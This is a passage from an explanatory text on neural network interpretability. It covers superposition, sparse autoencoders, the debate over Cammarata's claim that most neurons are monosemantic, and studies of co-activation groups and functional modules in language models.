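A layer with two neurons and three features is enough to work out when superposition pays. Suppose each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and each is present on a share $p$ of the inputs, independently of the others. The layer could give one neuron to each of two features and ignore the third. Or it could represent the features by three directions 120° apart:

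$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

Each feature's bracket lists the activations of the first and second neurons when only that feature is present. If several features are present, each neuron's activation is the sum of its numbers for those features. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's two numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero.

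When only the first feature is present, the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0. All three readings are correct, although there are only two neurons. When the first two features are present, each of them reads as 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, the directions cancel and every feature reads as 0.

The squared errors add up to 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are. The expected error is therefore

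$$3p^2(1-p)\times 0.5 + p^3\times 3 = 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3.$$

If the layer ignores the third feature, its best constant guess for that feature is $p$, and the expected error is $p(1-p)$.

| Share of inputs with each feature | Error, third feature ignored | Error, three overlapping directions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 33.3% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

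Overlapping the features reduces the error when each one is present on less than a third of the inputs. At 1%, the error is about 65 times smaller. But the neurons then no longer stand for one feature each. The second neuron, for example, outputs 0.87 for the second feature and −0.87 for the third.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. When Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet, each new neuron was a mixture of the old ones, but the layer had no more features than before.

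Elhage and colleagues knew the features of their toy networks in advance. Nobody has a list of InceptionV1's features, so superposition remained one possible explanation for neuron 4e:55.

### Looking for the hidden features

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, the dictionary-learning network mentioned earlier. If $x$ is the list of activations in a layer, the autoencoder calculates

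$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The list $f$ is usually much longer than $x$. Each entry is the strength of one dictionary item, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that item's direction. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is large when $\hat{x}$ is a poor copy of $x$. The second grows with the sum of the strengths, so training pushes most of them to zero.

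Suppose only the second feature from the example above is present, so the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains this direction can reproduce them with one item at strength 1. A dictionary with one item for each side of each neuron needs two items, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, for a total of 1.37. Both reproduce the activations exactly, but training penalises total strength, so it favours the dictionary that contains the feature's direction.

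In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method on a one-layer transformer. They decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones that respond to DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. A human rater who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

Finding a compact description of activations with an autoencoder doesn't show that the network computes with it. Some of the structure may come from the text. Researchers tested this by training autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Common summary scores for the features often failed to separate the trained transformers from the random ones. One suggested reason is that text already mixes many features together, and a random network largely preserves that mixture. Some features in trained transformers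 clearly came from learning, but being interpretable doesn't prove that a feature was learned.

### A detector of V shapes

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejecting the reading of 4e:55 that he had helped to establish. He now works at Goodfire, an American company that develops tools for understanding neural networks. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata had seen the grid of cats and cars hundreds of times but had never asked what single thing the neuron might detect. When he did, he almost immediately saw a V shape.

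A cat's face has a V shape, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* includes a Dobermann's face and a snail's shell as examples that don't excite the neuron. In a revision on 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share.

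He also reports more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect one pose across cars, dogs and other objects. If he is right, 4e:55 supports the hypothesis after all, since the network could use one shape detector for many kinds of object.

The responses to pool tables and bullet trains are better evidence that the neuron detects V shapes than the responses to cats and cars, because neither of the original descriptions predicts them. But V shapes are common. Finding one in 90 of the 100 pictures that most excite a neuron would mean little if 80 of 100 random photographs also contained one. A stronger test would be to choose pictures by their shapes, without looking at the neuron's activations, and check whether the shapes predict its response.

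### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several things, comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one feature, then comes to detect related features, and then features related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

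Under superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely occur together, even if they have nothing in common, whereas under recursive generalisation they share it because the network treats them as similar. Cammarata thinks superposition is rare enough to ignore when studying a network, though he doesn't rule it out. He says a neuron can also look mixed because of poor tools, poor explanations made with those tools, or poor learning by the network.

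A neuron's responses can follow a simple pattern that a poor explanation misses. In a large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. These inputs seemed unrelated until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them. Translating the Bengali also revealed a connection to "pr".

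He then reports two preliminary audits:

| Model | What he counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 500 randomly sampled neurons | about 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | neuron poles | about 90% have one main job, often with small related offshoots |
| | | about 7% have two related jobs |
| | | 2% to 4% are not yet understood |

A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activations. Cammarata says he found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

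Goodfire published two more papers after the essay. One, by Shilov and colleagues, studies Llama-3.1-8B and is motivated partly by Cammarata. It also summarises the other, *Neurons as an interpretable basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026). According to that summary, computations in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B need relatively few neurons, and short descriptions of neurons can predict their strong activations. Predicting activations is a better test of a description than plausibility, because a wrong description can fail it. However, predicting strong activations doesn't show what the neurons do when they are only weakly active.

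### How much the audits establish

In 2023, Cammarata and others at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. As Mowshowitz points out, this figure is not directly comparable with the 90% for Qwen3-32B. The two figures come from different models, and the first is a share of neurons while the second is a share of poles. They also rest on different criteria. In 2023, a language model wrote an explanation of each neuron, another used it to predict the neuron's activations, and the explanation had to score above a fixed level. In the new audits, the test is whether a neuron or pole has one main meaning or job.

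The 1.7% and 70% figures are more comparable because both concern GPT-2 XL. Sampling error can't explain the difference, since a random sample of 500 gives a margin of about four percentage points. But both the tools and the criterion changed, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. Applying the 2023 test to the new explanations could show this.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

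Each step in the "iy" neuron's history makes sense, but a chain of sensible steps can connect almost any two things. The reuse hypothesis depends more on what later layers do with the neuron than on how it came to respond to each thing. If later layers use its response to "iy" to complete spellings and its response to "do it yourself" to predict words about home repairs, the neuron has two functions, even if the path between them was natural.

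Counting poles rather than neurons also makes a high figure easier to reach. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job on each side, and those two jobs might be unrelated. In the example with three features, the first neuron's positive pole responds only to the first feature. The second neuron's positive pole responds only to the second feature, and its negative pole only to the third. Three of the four poles therefore have one job even though the layer was built to be in superposition, so the share of poles with one job can't show whether superposition is present.

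People are also good at finding a theme in a set of examples. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that Szegedy and colleagues studied image networks in 2013 and found individual neurons no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. Bau and colleagues later found that individual neurons were easier to interpret than random mixtures in AlexNet. An audit would therefore be more convincing if the auditors also examined random mixtures, without knowing which examples came from mixtures and which from single neurons, and found one main job much less often in the mixtures.

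What a neuron appears to detect also depends on the examples chosen. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in one collection of text seemed to share a simple pattern, but those from another collection seemed to share a different one. The reverse happened with the "pr" neuron, whose responses looked unrelated until Cammarata found what they shared. In both cases, correcting the first description required more varied inputs.

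Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that even if researchers understand some of what a neuron does, they will find it hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture. A neuron that detects pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron. Cammarata allows for small offshoots and some use of low activations, so he and Nanda disagree partly about whether this remaining behaviour matters.

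Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and it has sold a tool for inspecting and controlling models since December 2024. Customers have more reason to buy such tools if networks are easier to understand than they seemed. But the essay also goes against that interest by arguing that researchers may be able to do without methods such as sparse autoencoders. According to Contrary Research, Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on Llama 3.3 70B for this product. Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis, and the case for it would be stronger if researchers outside Goodfire repeated the audits.

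### Evidence from other research

The most direct support for working with neurons comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. Circuits built from the neurons in a transformer's MLPs (the fully connected parts of its layers) were as small as those built from autoencoder features. On subject–verb agreement, they also reproduced the model's behaviour just as faithfully.

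Each number in an MLP's output is a weighted sum over all the neurons in that MLP, so a circuit built from outputs may need far more units than one built from the activations before this sum. Arora and colleagues used those activations.

They also found groups of neurons for intermediate steps in addition, finding opposites in several languages, and answering multi-step questions. These results concern what the model computes, so they don't depend on anyone's judgement of what a neuron means. But a small circuit can still contain polysemantic neurons. A neuron that helps with plural verbs might do something unrelated in a sentence about cooking, and a test on plural verbs would not reveal it.

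Human judgements, however, count against reading neurons directly. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how easily people recognise what neurons and learned dictionary features respond to in image classifiers. People found the dictionary features easier to interpret, especially in deeper layers. One of the researchers, Thomas Fel, also worked on Goodfire's study of Llama, so this evidence doesn't come from a rival group.

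However, the experiments show which units people find easier to interpret, and are weaker evidence about which units the network uses. People recognise a cat more readily than a pose that cats share with cars, and Cammarata needed years to notice the V shape. If a neuron detects the pose, most observers will see a mixture in its pictures and rate it as less interpretable than a feature that responds only to cats.

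Results in language models are similar. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that learned features score higher than individual neurons on standard interpretability tests. The highest scores go to transcoders, which learn to imitate what an MLP does instead of copying its activations. But the paper's subtitle describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". When a learned feature coincides with a neuron, both approaches have found the same detector, so the feature's high score is also evidence that the neuron is interpretable.

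Training can make neurons easier to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested a language model that allows only a few neurons to be active at a time. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the passages that activated it most strongly. GPT-4o-mini then used the description to sort 20 new passages into ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy was 43% higher than for an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well, which implies about 61% for the ordinary one.

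The ordinary transformer's poor result is evidence against the claim that most neurons are already clean. It may partly reflect weak explanations, which Cammarata blames for many failures, or the size of the model, since he says bigger models learn narrower neurons. But the same explainer did much better with the sparse model, so the two models' neurons must differ in how easily a short description captures them.

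Gong, Lai and colleagues found in *Signal in the Noise* that polysemantic structure, or which features share a neuron, transfers across language models with different designs and training methods. They conclude that the combinations are not random and reflect stable associations between meanings, some of which people can't yet make sense of. If networks combined features arbitrarily, separately trained models would combine different ones.

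Recursive generalisation predicts this, but superposition may too. The three-feature example shows that overlap does little harm when features rarely occur together, and the same features will rarely occur together for models trained on similar text. To separate the explanations, researchers would need pairs of features that are similar in meaning but often occur together, and unrelated pairs that almost never do. Recursive generalisation predicts more sharing in the similar pairs, while superposition predicts more in the unrelated ones.

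### What each reading predicts for a co-activation graph

For an ordinary sample of cats and cars, all three readings can produce the same edges, since reuse and mixing give equal correlations in the tiger and zebra example. But a researcher could build one graph from pictures of cats alone, another from cars alone and a third from other pointed objects, then compare the neighbours of 4e:55:

| Reading | Cats only | Cars only | Other pointed objects |
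|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mixture | detectors for parts of cats | detectors for parts of cars | few or no edges |
| Superposition | neurons that together represent cats, most with other functions too | a different, overlapping set that represents cars | few strong edges |
| V shape | other detectors of shape and pose | the same detectors | the same detectors |

Under superposition, the sets of neurons that represent different features overlap, so an algorithm that puts each neuron in only one community would have to split some of those sets. Graphs of autoencoder features should divide more cleanly than graphs of neurons.

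Superposition can also leave two neurons unconnected in the graph even though they share features. In the two-neuron layer, the second and third features each use both neurons. The second makes the neurons vary in opposite directions, and the third makes them vary together. If the two features are equally common, their contributions to the correlation cancel and it is exactly 0. A co-activation graph would then show no edge between the neurons, although a later layer needs both to read either feature.

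If Cammarata is right that most neurons respond strongly to one main feature and weakly to some others, the choice of similarity measure affects which responses the graph reflects. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 for its main feature, on 1% of inputs, and 0.5 for other features, on 30% of inputs. The main feature contributes 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the average squared activation, while the weaker responses contribute 0.30 × 0.5² = 0.075. Pearson correlations would therefore mostly reflect the main feature. In a graph that counts any activation above zero as "on", only one in 31 "on" inputs would involve the main feature. The Spearman correlation that Horta and colleagues used has a similar problem, because ranking discards the size of the gap between 0.5 and 10.

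None of these graphs would show how InceptionV1 uses 4e:55. To find out, a researcher could switch the neuron off and test the network on cats and cars photographed from different angles. If later layers use it as a V-shape detector for both, accuracy should fall much more on views where the cat or car looks pointed than on views where it looks round.

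## Co-activation groups in language models

Groups of neurons that are active together can be useful even if nobody knows what they detect. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) used such groups to make language models run faster. The method applies to the feed-forward layers of transformers (the MLPs of the previous section), which hold nearly two-thirds of the weights. In a version of the language model T5 with 700 million weights, 90% of inputs activated less than 5% of the neurons in these layers. A neuron that outputs zero adds nothing to its layer's output, so a program that could predict which neurons would be off could skip them.

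### Running a few groups at a time

The paper's name refers to mixtures of experts, networks whose layers contain several sub-networks (experts) and run only some of them on each input. Designers normally build the experts in before training. Zhang and colleagues instead divided up a model that had already learned, without changing its weights:

1. Record the activations on training examples, and link every two neurons $n$ and $m$ in a layer with the weight $\sum_x h_n^{(x)} h_m^{(x)}$. Here $h_n^{(x)}$ is neuron $n$'s activation on input $x$ after the ReLU, so an input adds to the edge only if both neurons are on.
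2. Divide this co-activation graph into groups of 32 neurons with strong links inside each group. In the 700-million-weight model, the 4,096 neurons in each layer form 128 groups.
3. Train a small network, the selector, to predict each group's total activation from the layer's input.
4. On a new input, run only the groups with the highest predicted totals.

If 5% of a layer's 4,096 neurons are active, that is about 205 neurons. If the same neurons were always active together, seven groups could hold them all and the model could skip the other 121. If the active neurons were spread randomly across the groups, about 81% of the groups would contain at least one.

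The edge weight does not correct for how often each neuron activates. This would be a flaw in a search for shared features, but it matters little here because the model has to run frequently active neurons on most inputs anyway.

The divided models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10% to 30% of the feed-forward weights. Larger models needed a smaller share. On two of the three main tasks, the largest T5 kept nearly 98% of its performance with 10% of the neurons, while the smallest needed 30% to 40%. Using a quarter of the feed-forward weights doubled the model's speed on a CPU but increased it by only 20% on a GPU.

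Zhang and colleagues also tried random groups and groups of neurons with similar incoming weights. The table gives accuracy on a reading comprehension test when the 700-million-weight model used 20% of its neurons. With all its neurons, it scored 81.3%.

| Groups | Trained selector | Ideal selector | One neuron stands for its group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.0% | 80.0% | 29.2% |
| Similar weights | 78.7% | 80.9% | 41.8% |
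| Co-activation | 79.0% | 80.8% | 54.7% |

The ideal selector chooses groups by their actual activations, which saves no time because the model has to calculate every activation first. With this selector, even random groups scored 80.0%. Most of the preserved performance therefore comes from the small number of active neurons, not from how well they are grouped.

The last column shows more about the groups. Here the selector scores each group using the incoming weights of one randomly chosen neuron. This works badly for random groups but much better for co-activation groups, whose members are easier to predict from one another. With a trained selector, co-activation groups lose their advantage over weight-based groups, which did equally well on one of the other two tasks and slightly better on the other.

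None of these results requires a group to have one meaning. Suppose a group is active only for legal text and recipes, two unrelated subjects. The selector only has to predict when the group will be active, so it can still learn when to run it, and the model can safely skip it on all other text.

The selector's choices are weak evidence of specialisation. In the smallest T5, it chose some groups for more than 80% of inputs and others for less than 10%. In the last layer of the encoder (the part that processes the input), the inputs that activated a rarely chosen group were more similar to one another than to other groups' inputs. But inputs can be similar inside the model without sharing any feature that a person would recognise.

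The method also depends on neurons that output exactly zero. BERT uses a smoother activation function, so Zhang and colleagues first replaced it with a ReLU and briefly retrained the model. Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, later used this kind of division during fine-tuning to turn ordinary models into mixtures of experts without adding any weights.

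### Do the groups have functions?

*MoEfication* did not establish what the groups do. Some of the same researchers studied this question in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They used the earlier method to divide each feed-forward layer of T5 into 16 groups, and compared T5 with Switch Transformer, a model with 16 experts built into every second layer.

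They defined 576 yes-or-no tests. Of these, 529 asked which of two senses a word had in a sentence, 39 asked whether a statement of fact was correct, and eight came from language tasks such as judging sentiment. For each test, they ranked the neurons in a layer by how well each one's activation predicted the answer, and kept the top 1%. A group counted as functional for word senses, facts or tasks if it contained many more of the top neurons than an independent random spread would give. The table shows the share of groups that qualified:

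| Model and groups | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| T5, trained, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5, trained, *MoEfication* groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Switch Transformer, trained, random groups | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Switch Transformer, trained, its own experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |

A quarter of random groups in the trained T5 qualified for word senses because the tests are not independent. A neuron that ranks highly on 50 of the 529 tests counts 50 times, which can be enough to make its whole group qualify. The *MoEfication* groups should therefore be compared with random groups of the same trained neurons. That comparison gives modest evidence of grouping by function for word senses and strong evidence for tasks.

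Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to T5's activations. They divided its layers more finely, into 96 groups, and used four tasks to choose the groups that best predicted the answers. Disturbing 10% of the groups in the last four layers reduced average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. When they disturbed more than 6% of the neurons, disturbing whole groups did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually chosen neurons, including those that best predicted the answers.

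This suggests that the neurons in a group work together, but it is weaker evidence that each group has its own function. The noise also reduced performance on five tasks that weren't used to choose the groups. The groups might do something that all nine tasks need, or the noise might have disrupted the last layers in general. The random comparison added noise to scattered neurons, so it can't show whether noise in an unselected *MoEfication* group would have done as much harm. Noise in a group that predicts none of the tasks would be a better control.

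Researchers restricted the last four layers of Switch Transformer to chosen experts and then fine-tuned the model. Average performance on seven tasks was 74.45 with only the functional experts, 72.78 with an equal number of other experts, and 73.23 with the unrestricted model. The gap between the two groups of experts may be small partly because the other experts can learn the tasks during fine-tuning.

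The groups' functions also settled early in training. The ranking of groups by how well they predicted each test became largely stable after about 15% of the training steps, while the ranking of individual neurons took about 75%. Averaging over many neurons gives a steadier measure than a single neuron, which could explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because the rankings of random groups settled later than those of the *MoEfication* groups.

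### Linking modules through skills

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) looked for human skills in modules, which are much larger units than neurons. Each module is a whole weight matrix, such as one in an attention or feed-forward layer. They studied Llama, a chat version of Llama, and Vicuna, each with about seven billion weights.

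The researchers linked the modules indirectly, through skills. ChatGPT 3.5 listed the skills needed for up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets. For each dataset, they pruned the model they were studying and recorded how much of every module survived. A skill and a module are strongly linked if pruning for the datasets that need the skill tends to preserve the module. Two modules are strongly linked if they connect to the same skills.

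An edge in this graph is only indirectly related to co-activation, because it can link two modules that no dataset preserves together. For example, if one dataset preserves module A, another preserves module B, and ChatGPT labels both datasets as needing "reasoning", the graph links A and B.

Bhandari and colleagues used the Louvain algorithm to find communities of modules and communities of skills. The module communities differed in their mix of skills, but the skill communities did not match standard categories such as memory, executive function and social cognition. Changing the amount of pruning did not improve the match.

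To test whether the communities mattered for learning, they fine-tuned the community linked to a set of skills, a random set of modules of the same size, or all the modules. Fine-tuning the matching community changed the weights most, but was not clearly more accurate than fine-tuning the random set. Fine-tuning all the modules gave the highest accuracy.

The random comparison makes this a useful negative result for whole modules. It is weaker evidence about neurons, since a matrix with millions of weights could contain many small groups with different functions. Fine-tuning also tests where a model can learn a skill, which may not be where it already performs that skill.

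### Sorting neurons and texts together

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted neurons and texts into modules at the same time, without choosing the skills in advance. Each module consists of a set of neurons and a set of texts on which those neurons are unusually active. They applied the method to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights.

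Their algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron to the module that raises a score most, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. The score is the average activation inside the modules (after rescaling each neuron's activations) multiplied by a measure of balance:

$$B = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}.$$

$K$ is the number of modules, and $|U_k|$ and $|S_k|$ are the numbers of neurons and texts in module $k$. Suppose there are 100 neurons, 100 texts and two modules. If each module has 50 neurons and 50 texts, $B$ is 2,500. If one module has 90 of each and the other has 10 of each, $B$ is about 198. The uneven division scores higher only if its average activation is more than 12 times as high. The method therefore strongly favours modules of similar size, whether or not the model's functions are similar in size.

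The modules had recognisable subjects. With ten modules in the 3-billion-weight model, one covered algorithmic programming. With 20, one covered analysing and debugging code and another covered software and system programming. A general writing module similarly gave way to modules for creative, formal and professional writing.

Yu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict a text's category from the average activation of each module. With ten modules in the largest model, the classifier was right 75.4% of the time, only slightly better than the 73.4% achieved with the best of five other clustering methods.

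In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues don't compare the modules with random groups or switch the modules off. They show that each module's neurons respond much more strongly to its own texts than to other modules' texts. But the search groups neurons with the texts that activate them, so some contrast would appear even if the activations were random numbers. Running the algorithm on shuffled activations would show how much contrast the search produces by itself.

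Even a contrast well above that level would not show what the neurons do. Texts about mathematics contain many digits, so a neuron that only detects digits would be placed in the mathematics module. The method also assigns each neuron to exactly one module. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron can have several functions, and treat the assigned module as representing its main one.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

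Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with human abilities in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain, although many of the tasks have never been given to people in a brain scanner.

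Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. For example, "The keys" calls for "are" where "The key" calls for "is". Han and colleagues gave each neuron an attribution score:

$$\text{score} = (\text{activation on original}-\text{activation on alternative})\times\text{gradient}.$$

The gradient measures how much the preference for the correct answer changes with the neuron's activation. A neuron that outputs 3 for "The keys" and 1 for "The key", with a gradient of 0.4, scores (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8. A neuron that outputs 5 for both scores 0, as does any neuron that responds only to wording shared by the two prompts. This is an advantage over co-activation, which would link neurons that respond to the same instructions.

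For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They linked tasks, rather than neurons, by how much these sets overlapped, measured with the Jaccard coefficient. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. They shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times and found that a difference this large was very unlikely to occur by chance. A clustering algorithm without access to the labels also recovered most of the four domains.

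An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons, so most of those neurons differ even within a domain. The 3.0% overlap between domains is lower but still far above chance, since two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05%, or 0.15% if all the neurons came from the same third of the layers. The domains therefore have only partly distinct neurons.

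To test causal roles, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and, while the model performed a second task, replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the second task's alternative prompt. Averaged over the six models, accuracy fell by 25.9 points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The cross-domain result is a good control because it comes from changing the same number of neurons, which also matter to some other task.

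This replacement doesn't just remove information. It supplies evidence for the wrong answer. In one model with 32 billion weights, the researchers also tried replacing activations with their averages:

| Source of the neurons | Misleading values: same domain | Misleading values: other domains | Average values: same domain | Average values: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
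| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The figures are percentage-point drops in accuracy. Substituting average values reduced accuracy much less, though still more within a domain than outside it. The model can therefore perform these tasks fairly well without the selected neurons, even though false information in them can cause errors.

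The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between damage inside and outside the domain was not statistically significant over all six models. Specialisation is sharpest in a small number of neurons, and the separation between domains weakens as the sets grow. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them.

These results are good evidence of reuse, because neurons found with one task also mattered for other tasks that required a similar ability. But they don't show that the neurons are best described by domain. Five of the eight language tasks depend on whether a word is singular or plural, so much of the damage within the language domain could come from disrupting detectors for grammatical number. A network that reused such a detector for verbs, determiners and invented nouns would fit the reusable-feature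 hypothesis well, even if it had no single module for language.

Shared vocabulary is another possible explanation, since physical tasks involve words for materials and social tasks involve words for feelings. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, which represents word meanings but couldn't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from the rest, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Han and colleagues also report that similarity between prompts doesn't fully account for the overlap. GPT-2 is much smaller, so size could contribute to the contrast, but vocabulary alone seems unlikely to explain the result.

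Han and colleagues found that neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. This may explain why Bhandari and colleagues found no match with whole matrices, since a matrix in one of those layers would serve several domains.

It is less clear why the domains separate. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons stop computations from interfering with one another, and stop learning in one domain from damaging another, but their experiments don't test this. They note that training does not directly penalise active neurons, so a need to save energy, as in the brain, can't be the reason. They also cite a 2026 mixture-of-experts model by AlKhamissi and colleagues, which kept its reasoning performance when training gave the experts brain-like specialities. This suggests that specialisation needn't hurt performance, but it doesn't show that specialisation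 would have emerged without the designers' help.

### Graphs of autoencoder features

In a graph of neurons, a neuron that responds to both legal text and recipes has strong edges to the detectors for each subject, so it joins two otherwise separate groups, as in the example with tigers and zebras.

Researchers can instead use the features of a sparse autoencoder, the learned dictionary described in the previous section, as nodes. If the dictionary has separate features for legal text and recipes, each gets its own node and edges, and the false bridge disappears. Giving each feature its own node also helps when superposition hides a link between neurons, as in the earlier example of a layer with two neurons and three features.

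Changing the nodes doesn't change the text, however. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 passages are legal. One feature detects references to statutes and is on in 40 of them, while another detects Latin phrases and is on in 30. Both are on in 24, and neither is ever on outside legal passages. Their correlation is

$$\phi = \frac{24\times 954-16\times 6}{\sqrt{40\times 960\times 30\times 970}} = 0.68.$$

Within the legal passages the correlation is 0, because 24 × 4 − 16 × 6 = 0. The strong edge comes entirely from the subject of the passages, as with fur and grass in the photographs. Two features can each have one clear meaning and still be unconnected in the model's calculations.

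The edge also depends on how much text counts as one input. If the researcher recorded activations word by word, the two features would never be on together, because a reference to a statute and a Latin phrase occupy different words. Their correlation would be slightly negative. A graph built from whole passages mostly shows which features share a subject, while one built from single words shows which features are active on the same word.

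Text can even affect which nodes exist. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and always occur together in the text, each with strength 1. If every dictionary item has length 1, representing the features with two items takes a total strength of 2. A single item pointing halfway between the two directions can reproduce the same activations with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The autoencoder's penalty on total strength favours the single item, so the graph may have one node where the model has two features.

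A graph can also connect features whose directions are similar, instead of features that are active together. Yu and colleagues cite work by Templeton and colleagues in which clusters based on direction matched the features' meanings. Once the dictionary is fixed, a badly chosen sample can't add false edges to this graph, but similar directions don't show that later layers use the features together.

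A researcher could test whether the statute and Latin features work together by removing their contributions to the layer, first separately and then together, and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. Legal passages that contain only one of the two features would provide a comparison. If the model combines the features, removing both where they occur together should have an effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects.

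## Neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B, tested by removal

A researcher can test one pair of features by removing it by hand, but a language model contains far too many possible groups to test this way. Shilov and colleagues automated the process for the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model with eight billion weights. They built a graph from ten million prompts, found thousands of communities in it, and removed them to see whether the model's predictions changed. They started mostly from ordinary text, whereas the studies of skills and domains in the previous section started from tasks or questions that researchers had chosen.

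### From prompts to communities

The model has 32 layers, each with 14,336 neurons in its MLP. Half the prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from pages about mathematics. Shilov and colleagues added about 500,000 prompts aimed at particular behaviours, such as answering quiz questions and continuing computer code. For every prompt, they scored neurons only at the last position and listed the five with the highest attributions in each of the first 30 layers, giving 150 neurons per prompt. They then linked neurons that were listed together unusually often. They divided the graph with the Leiden algorithm and the Constant Potts Model, using six values of γ from 32 to 1,024. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were listed for more than 20% of prompts, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

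The weight of a link is a z-score, which is the number of shared prompts beyond what chance predicts, divided by the typical size of random fluctuations. Suppose two neurons each make the list on 10,000 of the ten million prompts. By chance, both would make the list on about 10 prompts, with fluctuations of about 3. Shilov and colleagues required a z-score of at least 8, which this pair reaches at 36 shared prompts. At γ = 256, the links inside a community must have an average weight of at least 256, which this pair would reach at about 820 shared prompts.

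A high z-score can come from a small relative excess over chance. If two neurons each make the list on a million prompts, chance predicts 100,000 shared prompts, and 2.5% more than that is enough for a z-score of 8. Neurons that make the list very often can therefore be linked by such small excesses, which is one reason to treat the communities only as candidates.

### Three tests of removal

Each test sets some neurons to zero at the last position and measures how much the model's prediction changes. The prediction is a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Shilov and colleagues compare the original probabilities $p$ with the new ones $q$ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

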